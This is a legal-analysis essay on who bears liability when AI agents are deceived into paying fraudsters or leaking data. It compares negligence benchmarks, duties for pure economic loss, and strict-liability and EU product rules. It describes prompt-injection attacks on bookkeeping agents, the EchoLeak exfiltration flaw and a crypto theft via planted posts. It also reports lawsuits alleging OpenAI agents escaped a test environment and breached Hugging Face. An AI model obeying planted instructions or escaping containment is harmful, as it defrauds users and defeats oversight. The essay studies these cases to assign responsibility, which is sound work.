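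One possible solution is to compare driver and machine in the conditions of the accident, as Abbott does in one of his own examples. Suppose a self-driving car is ten times safer than a human driver in general but only half as safe on ice, and a careful driver crashes on black ice. A court that looked only at the general safety records would blame her for not using the self-driving car, although she was the safer driver on that road.

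For deceived agents, the relevant condition is how skilled the attack was. A court could sort attacks into grades and compare failure rates within each. For a grade g, let f(g) be the share of attacks that succeed against the agent and p(g) the share that succeed against its peers. The agent falls below the standard in that grade if

f(g) > p(g).

Because p(g) rises with the skill of the attack, a court would automatically demand less of an agent that faced harder attacks. How to grade the attacks is a separate dispute, but suppose for now that experts have agreed on two grades. Both the agent and its peers face 1,000 attacks.

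| | Crude attacks that succeed | Skilled attacks that succeed | All attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 1 of 100 (1%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 181 of 1,000 (18.1%) |
| Its peers | 18 of 900 (2%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |

The agent fails less often than its peers against both crude and skilled attacks, yet its overall failure rate is more than four times theirs. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because nine in ten of the attacks on the agent were skilled, compared with one in ten of the attacks on its peers. Applying the peers' failure rates to the agent's mix of attacks corrects for this difference. The peers would have failed 227 times, 2 against crude attacks and 225 against skilled ones. The agent failed 181 times, about a fifth less often.

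The gap between the overall failure rates, 18.1% and 4.3%, is misleading but statistically solid, so a party could use it to mislead a court. It is far too wide to be chance, while the gaps within the grades could be. One failure in 100 crude attacks is consistent with a true rate anywhere from nearly zero to about 5%, and the peers' 25 failures in 100 skilled attacks with anything from about 17% to 35%. The figures therefore don't firmly establish that the agent is better, but they do show that it is nowhere near four times worse. Even if the peers' true rate against skilled attacks were 17%, they would have failed about 155 times against the agent's mix. A civil court, which only has to decide what is more likely than not, could still reasonably find for the agent.

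Ungraded rates can also make good precautions look harmful. Suppose the peers' deployers install a filter that removes 800 of the 900 crude messages before any agent reads them. Total losses fall from 43 to 27, but those 27 come from only 200 attacks, so the failure rate rises from 4.3% to 13.5%.

The graded benchmark is also flawed, because it doesn't account for an agent's exposure to attack. The agent in the example lost money 181 times and its peers 43 times, and the other 138 losses harmed their victims however skilled the attackers were. The agent may have attracted skilled attackers because its deployer let it make large payments without approval. Diamantis measures injuries against activity, as in accidents per mile driven. A rate per payment would count those extra losses against the deployer, while a rate per attack would not.

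The graded benchmark and the Hand formula can also lead to different conclusions. If each successful skilled attack costs 40,000 dollars, the agent's 180 failures cost 7.2 million dollars. A precaution that halved those failures would be worth up to 3.6 million dollars, whether or not the agent already outperformed its peers. Above-average resistance to skilled attacks is weak evidence of care if an inexpensive control would have stopped most of them.

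### Circularity and the missing reference class

Ramakrishnan, who would judge the developer's carelessness and not the model's, has the most developed objection to statistical baselines. He thinks comparing error rates stops working as the technology spreads. He grants that the comparison is appealing because it spares a court from having to assess the model's reasoning. A model may produce a diagnosis without any reasoning that a court could follow, let alone call careless.

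Suppose competent doctors overwhelmingly use a certain model to diagnose an illness. The model misdiagnoses a patient, who sues the developer. If the court compares the model's error rate with that of the relevant professionals, it is comparing the model with itself, because most of them use it. Ramakrishnan calls this kind of inquiry "viciously circular". Under this test, the model can't be negligent, whatever its faults, and the patient would have to sue the doctor for the doctor's own negligence.

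The arithmetic of the combined pool softens the objection a little. Let s be the share of an activity that the model performs, r its failure rate, and h the failure rate of everyone else. The combined rate is sr + (1 − s)h, and the model's rate exceeds it by

r − [sr + (1 − s)h] = (1 − s)(r − h).

For any share below 100%, this is positive exactly when r is greater than h. A model therefore fails whenever it does worse than the people and systems that work without it, even if they make up only a tenth of the market.

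But the remaining tenth may be unrepresentative. It might consist of tiny firms whose invoices criminals don't try to redirect. And in Ramakrishnan's example the doctors themselves rely on the model, so h is hardly different from r. Similarly, if clerks in accounts departments got used to approving whatever the agent proposed, their record would be hardly different from the agent's.

The best reply is to choose a comparator that doesn't depend on the model. One candidate is the record of human clerks from before agents arrived, though those figures would become outdated as frauds change. Abbott offers others, listing the customary, the average and the safest technology as possible benchmarks for comparing one computer with another. If a product that holds every changed account number for confirmation is on sale at a similar price, it doesn't matter that most of the market runs on one model.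 Two bookkeeping products built on the same model may also have different permissions and checks, and a court can learn something from comparing them, though mostly about the deployers.

Ramakrishnan also argues that general-purpose systems have no natural reference class. He imagines a generalist assistant that runs a smart home, malfunctions and burns the house down, and a coding agent that builds a replacement for a banned video site and fills it with illicit pornography. No group of people does either job in a way that would yield a useful baseline. Comparing the agent with other AI systems raises more choices. A court would have to decide whether to count only models with the same architecture, computing budget or task, and whether to compare bare models or the whole products that other companies have built around them. Ramakrishnan sees no principled way to make these choices, and he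 questions why another company's software should set the standard for the model's maker.

For many deceived agents, it is reasonable to define the class of comparable agents by the task. A bookkeeping product's underlying model may be able to do many other things, but the product pays invoices, and people have long paid invoices and fallen for false ones. To separate the model developer's contribution from the deployer's, testers could run rival models inside the same surrounding software and attack them all in the same way, though this would produce laboratory figures rather than a record of real losses.

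This comparison works less well when the agent's job is more unusual. Bankrbot, for example, took payment orders from public posts, including Grok's. No human cashier has ever worked that way, and the few comparable agents may all be badly designed.

### Weak averages and shared failures

Even a sound reference class may set a poor standard. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* discusses a crash between a Waymo self-driving car and a child near a school. The car did well compared with an average driver, because it detected the child and braked faster. But Koopman, whose argument the newsletter takes up, thinks it did worse than a careful driver, who would have seen the double-parked cars, crossing guard and children and slowed down before any child ran out.

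The redirected invoice has the same structure. An average clerk reads the message attentively and looks for signs of fraud, but a careful clerk telephones the supplier about any change of bank details, however genuine the message looks. If most firms skip the call, an agent that skips it too will match the average. A purely statistical benchmark therefore comes close to treating common practice as a complete excuse, which negligence law has never done.

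Averages are a particularly weak guide for AI agents because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 10,000 firms pay their invoices through human clerks, and any given fraudulent message fools 2% of them. A criminal who sends one message to every firm collects about 200 payments, or about 8 million dollars at 40,000 dollars each. Now suppose the firms all use agents built on one model, and out of 100 different fraudulent messages, two fool every copy and the rest fool none. The average failure rate is still 2%, but the criminal can subscribe to the product, test all 100 messages in private, and send every firm one that works, collecting 400 million dollars.

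Real agents are less uniform than this, because the same model can accept a request on one run and refuse it on the next. If the chosen message worked only six times in ten, the criminal would still take 240 million. The clerks and the agents have the same average record before the attack, so a benchmark built on that record would rate them as equally careful.

Defenders of the benchmark can point out that one repair can improve every copy of an agent at once. Microsoft repaired the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers for every customer, and no office had to retrain its staff. Once a repair is available, p(g) for that attack drops, and a deployer that hasn't applied it looks careless by comparison. The benchmark still doesn't help firms that lose money before the repair, but it has some force afterwards. Besides the average, a court could also ask for the highest success rate that skilled testers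 achieved when they were free to adapt their attacks to the agent. That figure is closer to what a criminal with a subscription to the agent would find. Both replies seem to apply to imitations as well as market leaders, provided that someone independent runs the tests.

### The three invoices

When the attack is a crude fake, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the comparison includes people. Suppose that clerks pay one crude fake in 1,000, other agents pay one in 50, and the wholesaler's agent pays one in 100. Compared only with other agents, the wholesaler's agent is fooled half as often as normal, so the wholesaler recovers nothing for a fraud that a junior clerk would have caught. But if clerks still handle nine-tenths of such messages, the combined rate for clerks and other agents is 0.29%. The agent's 1% is well above that, so the deployer would be liable. This is probably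 the right result, and it is a good reason to apply Diamantis's pool separately to each grade of attack. If the pool were applied to all attacks at once, the deployer might escape liability because the agent performed well against other grades.

In the imitated thread, a busy clerk could easily miss the extra letter in the sender's address, so an agent that missed it too would match the human average. But a few lines of ordinary code can compare the address with the one on file and catch the extra letter every time. If rival products include that check, an agent without it falls below the standard set by other agents, even though it reads no worse than a person. An attack that is sophisticated enough to fool a clerk may be trivial for software to detect, so a court would have to grade the attack's sophistication separately for each.

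In the hijacked mailbox example, comparing agents' conduct is more useful to a court than comparing how well they read, because the message contains no sign of fraud. Section 8.08 requires a human bookkeeper to use the care that bookkeepers normally use. If they normally telephone before changing a supplier's account number, one who relied on the email alone did not meet that standard. The agent may have had no way to telephone anyone and no instruction to hold the payment until somebody did. If so, its failure to check reflects the tools and permissions that the deployer chose for it.

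## Judging only the people behind the agent

A court could hold the deployer liable in the hijacked-mailbox case without asking how a bookkeeper, or another agent, would have behaved. The deployer let the agent change bank details and gave it no way to confirm them, and the court can ask whether that was careless. Some scholars think liability should depend only on whether the developer, the deployer or the user acted reasonably, and that the agent's conduct matters only as evidence about theirs.

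In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) start from the fact that AI programs lack human-like intentions. Many legal rules depend on what a wrongdoer meant or knew, so companies might escape them by having software do the work. To prevent this, Ayres and Balkin would apply objective standards, such as reasonable care, to the people and organisations that design, host and use these "risky agents".

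Ayres and Balkin discuss a language model that invents crimes and attributes them to a real person. They would judge its designers rather than compare the model with a careless journalist, because the model doesn't research a story before publishing it. The test would be whether the designers took reasonable care in choosing training material, building filters, testing the system and updating it as new threats appeared. The duty to update is especially relevant to deceived agents, since attackers keep changing their methods. Ayres and Balkin add that a warning doesn't excuse careless design. OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved would therefore not protect the company if it left out a sensible defence.

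The agent's behaviour can still be useful evidence. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts examine an AI system's pursuit of goals, capacity to predict and safety architecture as proxies for intent, foresight and care, and then trace these back to the people who shaped them. If an agent obeys a crude fake, its testing or filters were probably poor. Trusting a message from a hijacked mailbox reveals little about the agent's model, but perhaps a good deal about the controls around it.

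### A careful model and a careless developer

Ramakrishnan gives an example in which a court would reach the wrong result by judging the model. A malicious user wants instructions for making a chemical weapon and convinces a model that she needs them to defend against such a weapon. The model may have been as diligent as a reasonable person would have been before agreeing. Ramakrishnan thinks this diligence should not protect the developer if it had no reasonable system for monitoring conversations and such a system would have revealed the user's real purpose. The deceiver in his example is the model's own user and the danger is physical, but the reasoning also applies when an outsider deceives a bookkeeping agent.

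In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model tells someone a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the model made up the answer, a court might call it negligent. If the answer came from a faulty database the developer had attached to it, the court would have to decide whether the model should have trusted the database. Ramakrishnan finds it absurd for the developer's liability to depend on this, because a developer who carelessly supplied bad information is at fault however sensibly the model used it. A deployer that lets unverified emails overwrite its supplier records is in much the same position.

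Judging the model can also encourage companies to choose the wrong precautions. Ramakrishnan compares training a model to refuse suspicious requests with checking users' identities outside the model. If liability depends on whether the model itself was careless, the developer has some reason to prefer the training, even when the identity check would prevent at least as much harm.

The same problem arises with payments. Suppose, using invented figures, that a deployer's customers face ten frauds a year, each costing 40,000 dollars: five crude fakes, three imitated threads and two hijacked mailboxes. The deployer can afford only one improvement. Training the agent to be more suspicious of what it reads would stop the crude fakes and two of the imitated threads, leaving losses of 120,000 dollars. Holding every change of bank details until someone phones the supplier would stop nine of the ten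 frauds, leaving losses of 40,000 dollars.

If the deployer pays only when its agent reads a message less carefully than a reasonable bookkeeper would, the training may eliminate its liability, because the three messages that still deceive the agent could have fooled a careful reader. The telephone call leaves the agent as easy to fool as before, so the deployer would pay 40,000 dollars if the one remaining loss came from a crude fake. In that case, the deployer would owe less by choosing the training, even though it leaves customers with three times the loss. A court could avoid this by treating the telephone call as part of the agent's conduct, but it would then in effect be judging the deployer's choices.

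### The discount for replacing a clerk

The main weakness of this approach is that a firm may be able to reduce its liability by replacing people with software. Suppose an accounting firm employs a clerk to pay its clients' bills, and the clerk carelessly pays a fraudster. The firm is vicariously liable for the clerk's mistake, even if it hired, trained and supervised the clerk well. If an AI agent makes the same mistake, the firm is liable in tort only for its own carelessness, at least on the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 view that nobody is vicariously liable for an AI system.

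Ayres and Balkin think that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not, in general, lower a person's duty of care. They would hold people who use AI responsible for what it does on their behalf, much as principals answer for their agents, and also for training or supervising it carelessly. This goes further than judging the firm's own choices, so they only partly support judging just the people behind the agent.

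Ordinary negligence law can close much of the gap. An accounting firm that tells its clerks to telephone suppliers, but gives its software no equivalent step, is itself careless. The gap remains where the firm set everything up sensibly and the agent still blundered.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, gives an economic reason to accept some of these uncompensated losses. Under a negligence rule, the victim bears whatever harm remains after the defendant has taken proper care, so the victim also has a reason to be careful. This makes sense for people who choose to rely on an agent, such as the wholesaler, because they can decide how far to trust it and how much to check. Developers would then mainly need to give them clear, accurate information about the agent's weaknesses.

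Herbosch recognises two limits to this argument. First, developers can't fully predict how their systems will behave, so they can't fully inform customers, and the law should also push them to improve performance. Second, some people never chose to rely on the system, such as a patient whose doctor uses AI to read a scan or a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car. A stranger whose bank details an agent leaks is in the same position, since the stranger can't do anything to make the agent safer.

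### Yao's four requirements

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) makes the vague duty of reasonable care more specific with a "Reasonable Agent Standard", which, despite its name, applies to developers. Before any high-risk act, such as a large payment or something irreversible, the agent must describe its plan and get the user's approval. It must disclose its sources and uncertainty when a person may rely on its recommendation. While it works, it must periodically check that it is still pursuing the user's goals. The developer or deployer must keep tamper-evident logs of the agent's instructions, tool calls, approvals and permissions.

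Yao designed these requirements for agents that go beyond what their users authorised. In one of the paper's four cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. None of the four cases involves an outside attacker. Yao wants courts to identify when the agent departed from the user's authorisation, but a deceived agent may act within that authorisation throughout.

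Applying Yao's method to the redirected invoice shows this. A court would ask whether the log contains a goal set by the user, whether ordinary steps connect that goal to the harmful act, whether the agent had permission for the act, and whether the act was high-risk and lacked confirmation. The wholesaler wanted its suppliers paid, updating bank details is an ordinary step towards that, and the agent had permission to update them. Only the missing confirmation counts against the developer or deployer.

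The result would be different for EchoLeak, the flaw that let an outsider's email extract confidential files through Microsoft's Copilot. No ordinary chain of steps leads from an employee's question to sending company files to a stranger. Yao would probably classify this as "autonomous drift", for which the user bears no responsibility and the developer faces strict product liability. The developer's liability would then depend on whether the attacker gave the agent a new goal or a false fact to use in pursuing the old one. This distinction may be justified, since a developer can restrict an agent's goals more easily than it can ensure that the emails the agent reads are true. But Yao doesn't argue this, because the categories were not meant for attacks.

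The four requirements vary in how well they protect against deception:

| Requirement | Agent given a planted goal | Agent given a false fact |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before high-risk acts | Strong, if the user sees the real action | Weak, unless the user sees what has changed |
| Disclosure of uncertainty and sources | Some help | Strong, if it reveals that nobody has verified the fact |
| Checks during operation | Strong | Weak, because the agent is still pursuing the user's goal |
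| Tamper-evident logs | Useful as proof afterwards | Useful as proof afterwards |

In the hijacked mailbox case, the value of a confirmation screen depends almost entirely on what it shows. A wholesaler asked to approve a $40,000 payment to a regular supplier will probably approve it. If the screen also shows that the account number was changed last week based on an email that nobody has checked by phone, the wholesaler has a reason to stop. Even then, asking the user to confirm is a weaker precaution than calling the supplier, because the user may know no more than the agent. Yao also acknowledges that people may come to click through such screens out of habit.

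The logs could be more valuable in cases of deception than in the cases Yao discusses. After the Grok theft, the attacker deleted the post that started it, so the companies' records may be the best evidence of how the theft worked. Yao would let courts draw an adverse inference against a company whose logs are missing or selective, or make that company prove its case. This would also discourage a company from blaming an outsider for a fault in its own software.

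Yao considers the standard easy to audit because a court can check whether a feature exists without statistics. That is true, but a confirmation button that hides the changed account number would meet that test and stop hardly any frauds. A court would still have to weigh costs and risks in the ordinary way to decide whether the feature was good enough.

### Ordinary or professional care

A court that judges only people must also decide how far to defer to the customs of their trade. Under ordinary care, a jury can overrule those customs, while the professional standard makes them decisive and usually requires expert witnesses to prove them. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) stresses that the professional standard is neither higher nor lower than the ordinary one. A profession may demand more or less of its members than a jury would.

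Choi would reserve this deference for work in which uncertain science forces practitioners to rely heavily on judgement, bad outcomes are unavoidable, and society needs the service anyway. In 2024, Choi did not think AI services were essential enough to qualify, and favoured strict liability for now. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, Choi would move to the professional standard for matters of expert judgement and to ordinary care wherever experts can agree on a baseline.

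Choi's later stage suggests a sensible division for deceived agents. Competent researchers disagree about how to train a model to resist planted instructions without making it less useful, so the professional standard may suit that part of the developer's work. A deployer that decides whether an email alone can change a supplier's account number isn't exercising the same kind of judgement, because firms understood the danger of false invoices long before they had AI agents. If courts deferred to custom here, and most bookkeeping products skipped the telephone call, the wholesaler would lose its case because the industry was lax.

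Professional status also helps claimants. Choi notes that clients cannot sign away malpractice claims by contract, and that the Restatement treats malpractice as a prominent exception to contract-based limits on liability for financial loss. But the Restatement defines professions partly by traits such as education and licensing. Choi rejects that definition, though a court that accepted it might not treat unlicensed AI developers as professionals.

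### Pure economic loss

The exception matters because a fraud victim may otherwise have no negligence claim, however careless the developer was. The wholesaler lost 40,000 dollars, but nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. This is pure economic loss, and the common law imposes no general duty to take care to avoid causing it.

Ramakrishnan explains the rule through *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which accountants carelessly prepared an audit report for a client. A lender relied on the report, gave the client credit and lost money. New York's highest court held that the lender could not recover for negligence because it had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants. The rule covers careless acts as well as careless statements. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly dropped a steamboat's propeller but owed nothing to the firm that had hired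 the boat from its owner.

A claimant can escape the rule by showing a contract, reliance that the defendant invited, or some other dealing that created a special relationship. A claimant can also recover financial loss that follows from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. But foreseeability alone is not enough. Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts making clever remarks about the markets. Someone who trades on those remarks and loses money has no claim against the parrot's owner, even if the owner could easily have foreseen the loss. Under existing doctrine, a developer whose model causes a stranger financial loss is in a similar position to the owner.

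For the redirected invoice, the rule's effect depends on which company the wholesaler sues. The wholesaler may have a claim against the deployer under their subscription contract, though the contract's terms may restrict it. The wholesaler has probably never dealt with the developer, so to sue the developer in negligence, it would need to show something like invited reliance, perhaps because the developer had advertised the model to businesses as safe for handling payments. The exception that DeMott describes for principals suing their agents would help only if a court treated one of these companies as the wholesaler's agent.

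The supplier can normally still demand payment from the wholesaler. If the wholesaler goes bankrupt first, the supplier's loss resembles that of the firm that hired the steamboat. Someone whose private records leak may also struggle to recover damages, because negligence law protects people from emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. Victims of cryptocurrency theft have a somewhat better argument, since they might persuade a court that their tokens were property.

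The rule applies even when the precaution was obviously worthwhile. A developer might have been able to prevent millions of dollars in fraud by spending a few thousand, but the Hand formula only tests whether a duty was breached, and the developer owed none. The developer may also be the company whose care matters most, because one flaw in its model can affect every product built on it.

Courts have long worried that liability for financial loss would have no clear limit. AI agents make this worry more realistic, because one fraudulent message could fool agents at thousands of firms. A developer could reasonably fear liability on that scale, but the more firms an attack could reach, the more harm the developer's care could prevent. A complete exemption seems hard to justify where the developer knew of a specific flaw and could have fixed it cheaply.

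### Ramakrishnan's two repairs

Ramakrishnan would widen the developer's duty to include taking care not to release agents that commit intentional wrongs or crimes, or that do things that would count as such if a person did them. His main example is an agent that defrauds someone to keep its user's business profitable. He justifies this duty by arguing that many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, that most people would expect them to, and that the victims depend heavily on their care. The developer also made the agent, and so has a closer connection to it than an employer has to an employee.

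He finds support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a negligent-supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, causing purely economic loss. The majority emphasised that the bank knew or should have known that this employee was likely to commit fraud.

This duty doesn't fit the redirected invoice, because the bookkeeping agent is the instrument of someone else's fraud. A human bookkeeper who paid the fraudster in good faith would have committed no intentional wrong. Ramakrishnan also rejects the broader duty that would cover the case, arguing that a general duty not to enable other people's frauds would go too far. If a programmer teaches a young person to code and the student later commits online fraud, the victims should, in his view, rarely be able to sue the programmer.

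Some of his reasons still apply to deceived agents. The wholesaler depends on the developer's care, and an agent that obeys any text addressed to "the AI assistant" does so partly because of how its developer trained it. The teacher, by contrast, has no continuing control over the student and did not create the student's dishonesty.

A court could therefore adopt a narrower duty than the one Ramakrishnan rejects, requiring a developer to act on a particular weakness that it knows, or should know, outsiders are using to steal from its customers' users. This would extend the reasoning in *Moore* from a known danger in an employee to a known danger in a product. The duty would cover a developer that ignored repeated reports of the same planted instruction, but not one whose model was deceived by an email from a supplier's real address.

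Ramakrishnan's discussion of leaked information comes closer to deception. He considers a model that receives intimate information in confidence and then publishes it, and finds a compelling case for a duty of care, despite the cost to developers. An outsider can cause a similar leak by deceiving an agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, researchers obtained a Social Security number this way. The victim's interest in privacy is the same whether or not someone tricked the agent, so such a duty could cover both cases.

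Ramakrishnan's other proposed fix is a malfunction doctrine, under which clearly flawed behaviour by a model is enough to take a claim to a jury. The jury may then find for the claimant without expert evidence, but it doesn't have to. He thinks claimants need this help because developers know far more about their systems than anyone else, and many outside experts have financial or social ties to developers.

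He suggests two ways to define a malfunction. One is behaviour that would be seriously unlawful if a person did it, which again leaves out the honest but gullible bookkeeper. The other is behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation held by users or third parties. The second definition covers the crude fake, since any business would expect its bookkeeping agent not to take orders from a stranger. It may cover the imitated thread if customers reasonably expect software to detect an altered address. It doesn't cover the hijacked mailbox unless the deployer had promised the agent would verify every new account.

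The doctrine adapts *res ipsa loquitur*, under which a court may infer carelessness from the kind of accident that ordinarily results from it. The inference weakens as attacks become more skilled, because some will succeed even against well-built agents. The doctrine also helps only to prove breach, so a wholesaler that can prove a malfunction but has no relationship with the developer would still need the wider duty.

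### California's statute and the OpenAI suits

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as Civil Code section 1714.46, supports the focus on people. It bars developers, deployers and users from blaming the system's autonomy in their defense. But it does not create a duty of care or, as Yao observes, settle how they should share responsibility. It also has limited effect in deception cases, because defendants would blame the criminal, which the statute still allows.

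A plaintiff is already relying on the statute in a case about agents that nobody deceived. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer crime law and cites section 1714.46 to block the argument that the agents acted on their own. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

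California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on 16 November. He alleges more than 80 escapes from containment (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). He is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law and seeks an injunction and $2,500 for each proven violation (EconoTimes, 2026, *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches*). In the complaint, he argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

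These are still allegations, but they are an example of judging only the people behind the agent. In his complaint, Bonta focuses on OpenAI's choices about testing and oversight, and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. Neither suit is likely to settle the law on deceived agents, because both rest on statutes rather than on a common-law duty to prevent financial loss. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

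### The redirected invoice, party by party

If a court judges only the people, the deployer's central mistake in all three versions of the redirected invoice is that it let an email alone change where a supplier's money went. On the earlier invented figures, a telephone call costs less than the loss it prevents, so leaving it out was careless whether the message was crude or flawless. The deployer may also have left out a text filter or an address check, but the wholesaler doesn't need to prove those failures if the call would have stopped the payment. The attacker's skill therefore affects the result much less than it would if the court compared how well agents read.

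Whether the developer was at fault depends more on the attack. If its own tests had shown that the model often obeyed text addressed to AI assistants, and it released the model with no fix or warning, it was probably careless in the crude-fake case. The wholesaler would still struggle to recover damages from the developer because the loss is purely economic. In the hijacked-mailbox case, the developer may have done nothing wrong, since no reasonable training would have taught the model to recognise a false account number in a genuine thread.

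The wholesaler's conduct matters too. Suppose the product offered to hold every changed account for approval and clearly explained the risk, but the wholesaler switched the feature off to save time. Yao would let an informed, specific choice like this increase the user's share of the blame. A general setting such as "pay invoices automatically" should count for much less, because the wholesaler can turn it on without learning that an email can redirect the money.

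Finally, suppose the deployer did require a telephone call, but the fraudster had also taken over the supplier's telephone line and used it to confirm the new account. The developer, deployer and wholesaler all took reasonable care, and the 40,000 dollars is still lost. Under negligence, the wholesaler bears the whole loss. It could recover from the companies that profit from the agent only under a rule that makes them liable even when they were careful.

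## Liability without proof of carelessness

Strict liability would let the wholesaler recover its 40,000 dollars without proving that anyone was careless. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (October 2026), Hawthorne asked whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm third parties. Hawthorne was writing about "rogue" agents, but the same question applies to deceived ones.

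### The case for making the supplier pay

The law already imposes strict liability for a few activities, which means that people must pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable precautions. Weil, a law professor, gives the examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* of someone whose blasting showers a neighbour with rubble and someone whose pet tiger bites off a neighbour's hand. Both are strictly liable because the law considers these activities "abnormally dangerous", meaning uncommon and capable of creating large risks for others however careful people are. Weil would extend strict liability to the most advanced AI. Porcaro (2026) agrees in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, arguing that safeguards on advanced models are bound to be imperfect. Porcaro suggests that a victim might collect the whole loss from either the company that hosts a model or the one that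 uses it.

Part of the argument is about fairness. Desai writes in *‘Strict liability’* that the rule would shift risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit.

In the earlier invented example, a 15-dollar telephone call prevents 36 of the 40 dollars that fraud costs per request. Both negligence and strict liability give the deployer an incentive to make the call. Under negligence, the call frees the deployer from liability, and its customers bear the remaining 4 dollars. Under strict liability, the deployer pays the 4 dollars itself, so it spends 19 dollars per request with the call, compared with 40 without it.

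The two rules differ more when engineers could invent a better precaution. Suppose a new check would cost 1 dollar per request and halve the remaining loss. A court would be unlikely to call the deployer careless for failing to invent it, so negligence gives the deployer little reason to try. Under strict liability, the check would save the deployer 2 dollars for every dollar spent. This difference matters a lot for deceived agents because the best precautions may not exist yet.

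In a commentary for LawAI, Weil adds that liability works well for AI because people can probably trace much of the harm to particular systems and the companies behind them. That seems right for payments, where a log usually records which agent sent the money.

The rule also has drawbacks. A wholesaler that expects full repayment has less reason to watch its own accounts, though courts could award less to a careless victim. A dishonest wholesaler might even have an accomplice send the false bank details, then bill the deployer for the 40,000 dollars.

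### The attacker's skill under a strict rule

If the deployer were strictly liable for every payment its agent sent to a fraudster, it would owe 40,000 dollars in all three versions of the redirected invoice, whether the message was a crude fake or came from the supplier's real mailbox. Nobody would need to compare the agent with a bookkeeper or assess how sophisticated the attack was. As Porcaro notes, judges and juries would also not have to decipher cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care required.

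Even under strict liability, the attacker's skill could matter when a court decides whether the harm was foreseeable. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, points out that claimants must show foreseeability for strict liability as well as for negligence and product liability, and that AI companies often claim they can't know how a system reached a harmful decision. A deployer might argue that nobody could have foreseen a wholly new kind of attack. This argument would be weak for an agent that pays bills, because false invoices are an old kind of fraud.

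American courts probably won't adopt such a rule on their own. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that the law professor Ryan Calo thinks it unlikely under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. The Restatement reserves strict liability for activities that are not in common use and that create a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks training and deploying frontier models clearly meets the first condition because it takes so much computing power, and he treats the second as the key issue. A bookkeeping product meets the first condition less clearly, since thousands of ordinary businesses might use one.

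Porcaro also concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical harm rather than financial loss or stolen data. Courts might extend the doctrine to these harms, but state legislatures could change the rule more directly. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) likewise argues for changing the law.

### The analogy with an employer

The law professor Anat Lior has proposed treating AI systems by analogy with employees, whose employers are vicariously liable for their wrongs. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) similarly argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. After its chatbot promised a customer a discount, Air Canada tried unsuccessfully to avoid this kind of responsibility by arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

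Under the employment analogy, an employer can't defend itself by proving its own care, but it is liable only if the employee did something wrong. If a clerk reasonably believed the message from the hijacked mailbox, the clerk committed no tort and the employer owes nothing. A court that applied the same rule to software would have to decide whether the agent had behaved worse than a reasonable clerk or a comparable agent. It would therefore still need the reasonable-agent benchmark, and the attacker's skill would again affect liability.

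The court would also have to decide whose employee the agent resembles. If it resembles a clerk on the wholesaler's own payroll, the wholesaler bears the loss, because an employer can't claim compensation from itself. The analogy helps the wholesaler only if the agent resembles a clerk at an outside bookkeeping firm, with the deployer as that firm. It works better for strangers, such as someone whose bank details leak from a company's mailbox. They could sue the company whether a person or a program sent the details out.

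Lior told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share if their choices contributed to the harm.

### The European Union's directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the date as 9 December, but the EU corrected the text by a day in May 2026.)

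Software counts as a product under the directive, and DataGuidance notes that recital 13 treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The software company that sells the bookkeeping agent under its own name would therefore be a manufacturer. The directive also covers components, including digital services that a product needs to work, so the model's maker could be liable too if a flaw in the model made the whole product defective. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

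A claimant must then prove a defect, and here the attacker's skill matters again. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Anyone may expect a bookkeeping agent to ignore a stranger's order to skip its checks. It's harder to say that people may expect it to detect a fraudulent message sent in a genuine thread from a supplier's real address, although they may expect it to hold a changed account number until somebody confirms it. A competitor's better product does not by itself prove a defect, so this test is more lenient than a benchmark that compares an agent with its rivals.

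When assessing whether a product is defective, the court must consider any relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity. If the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes that it was defective. Similarly, in American negligence law, courts often treat the violation of a protective statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of carelessness, according to Lawfare.

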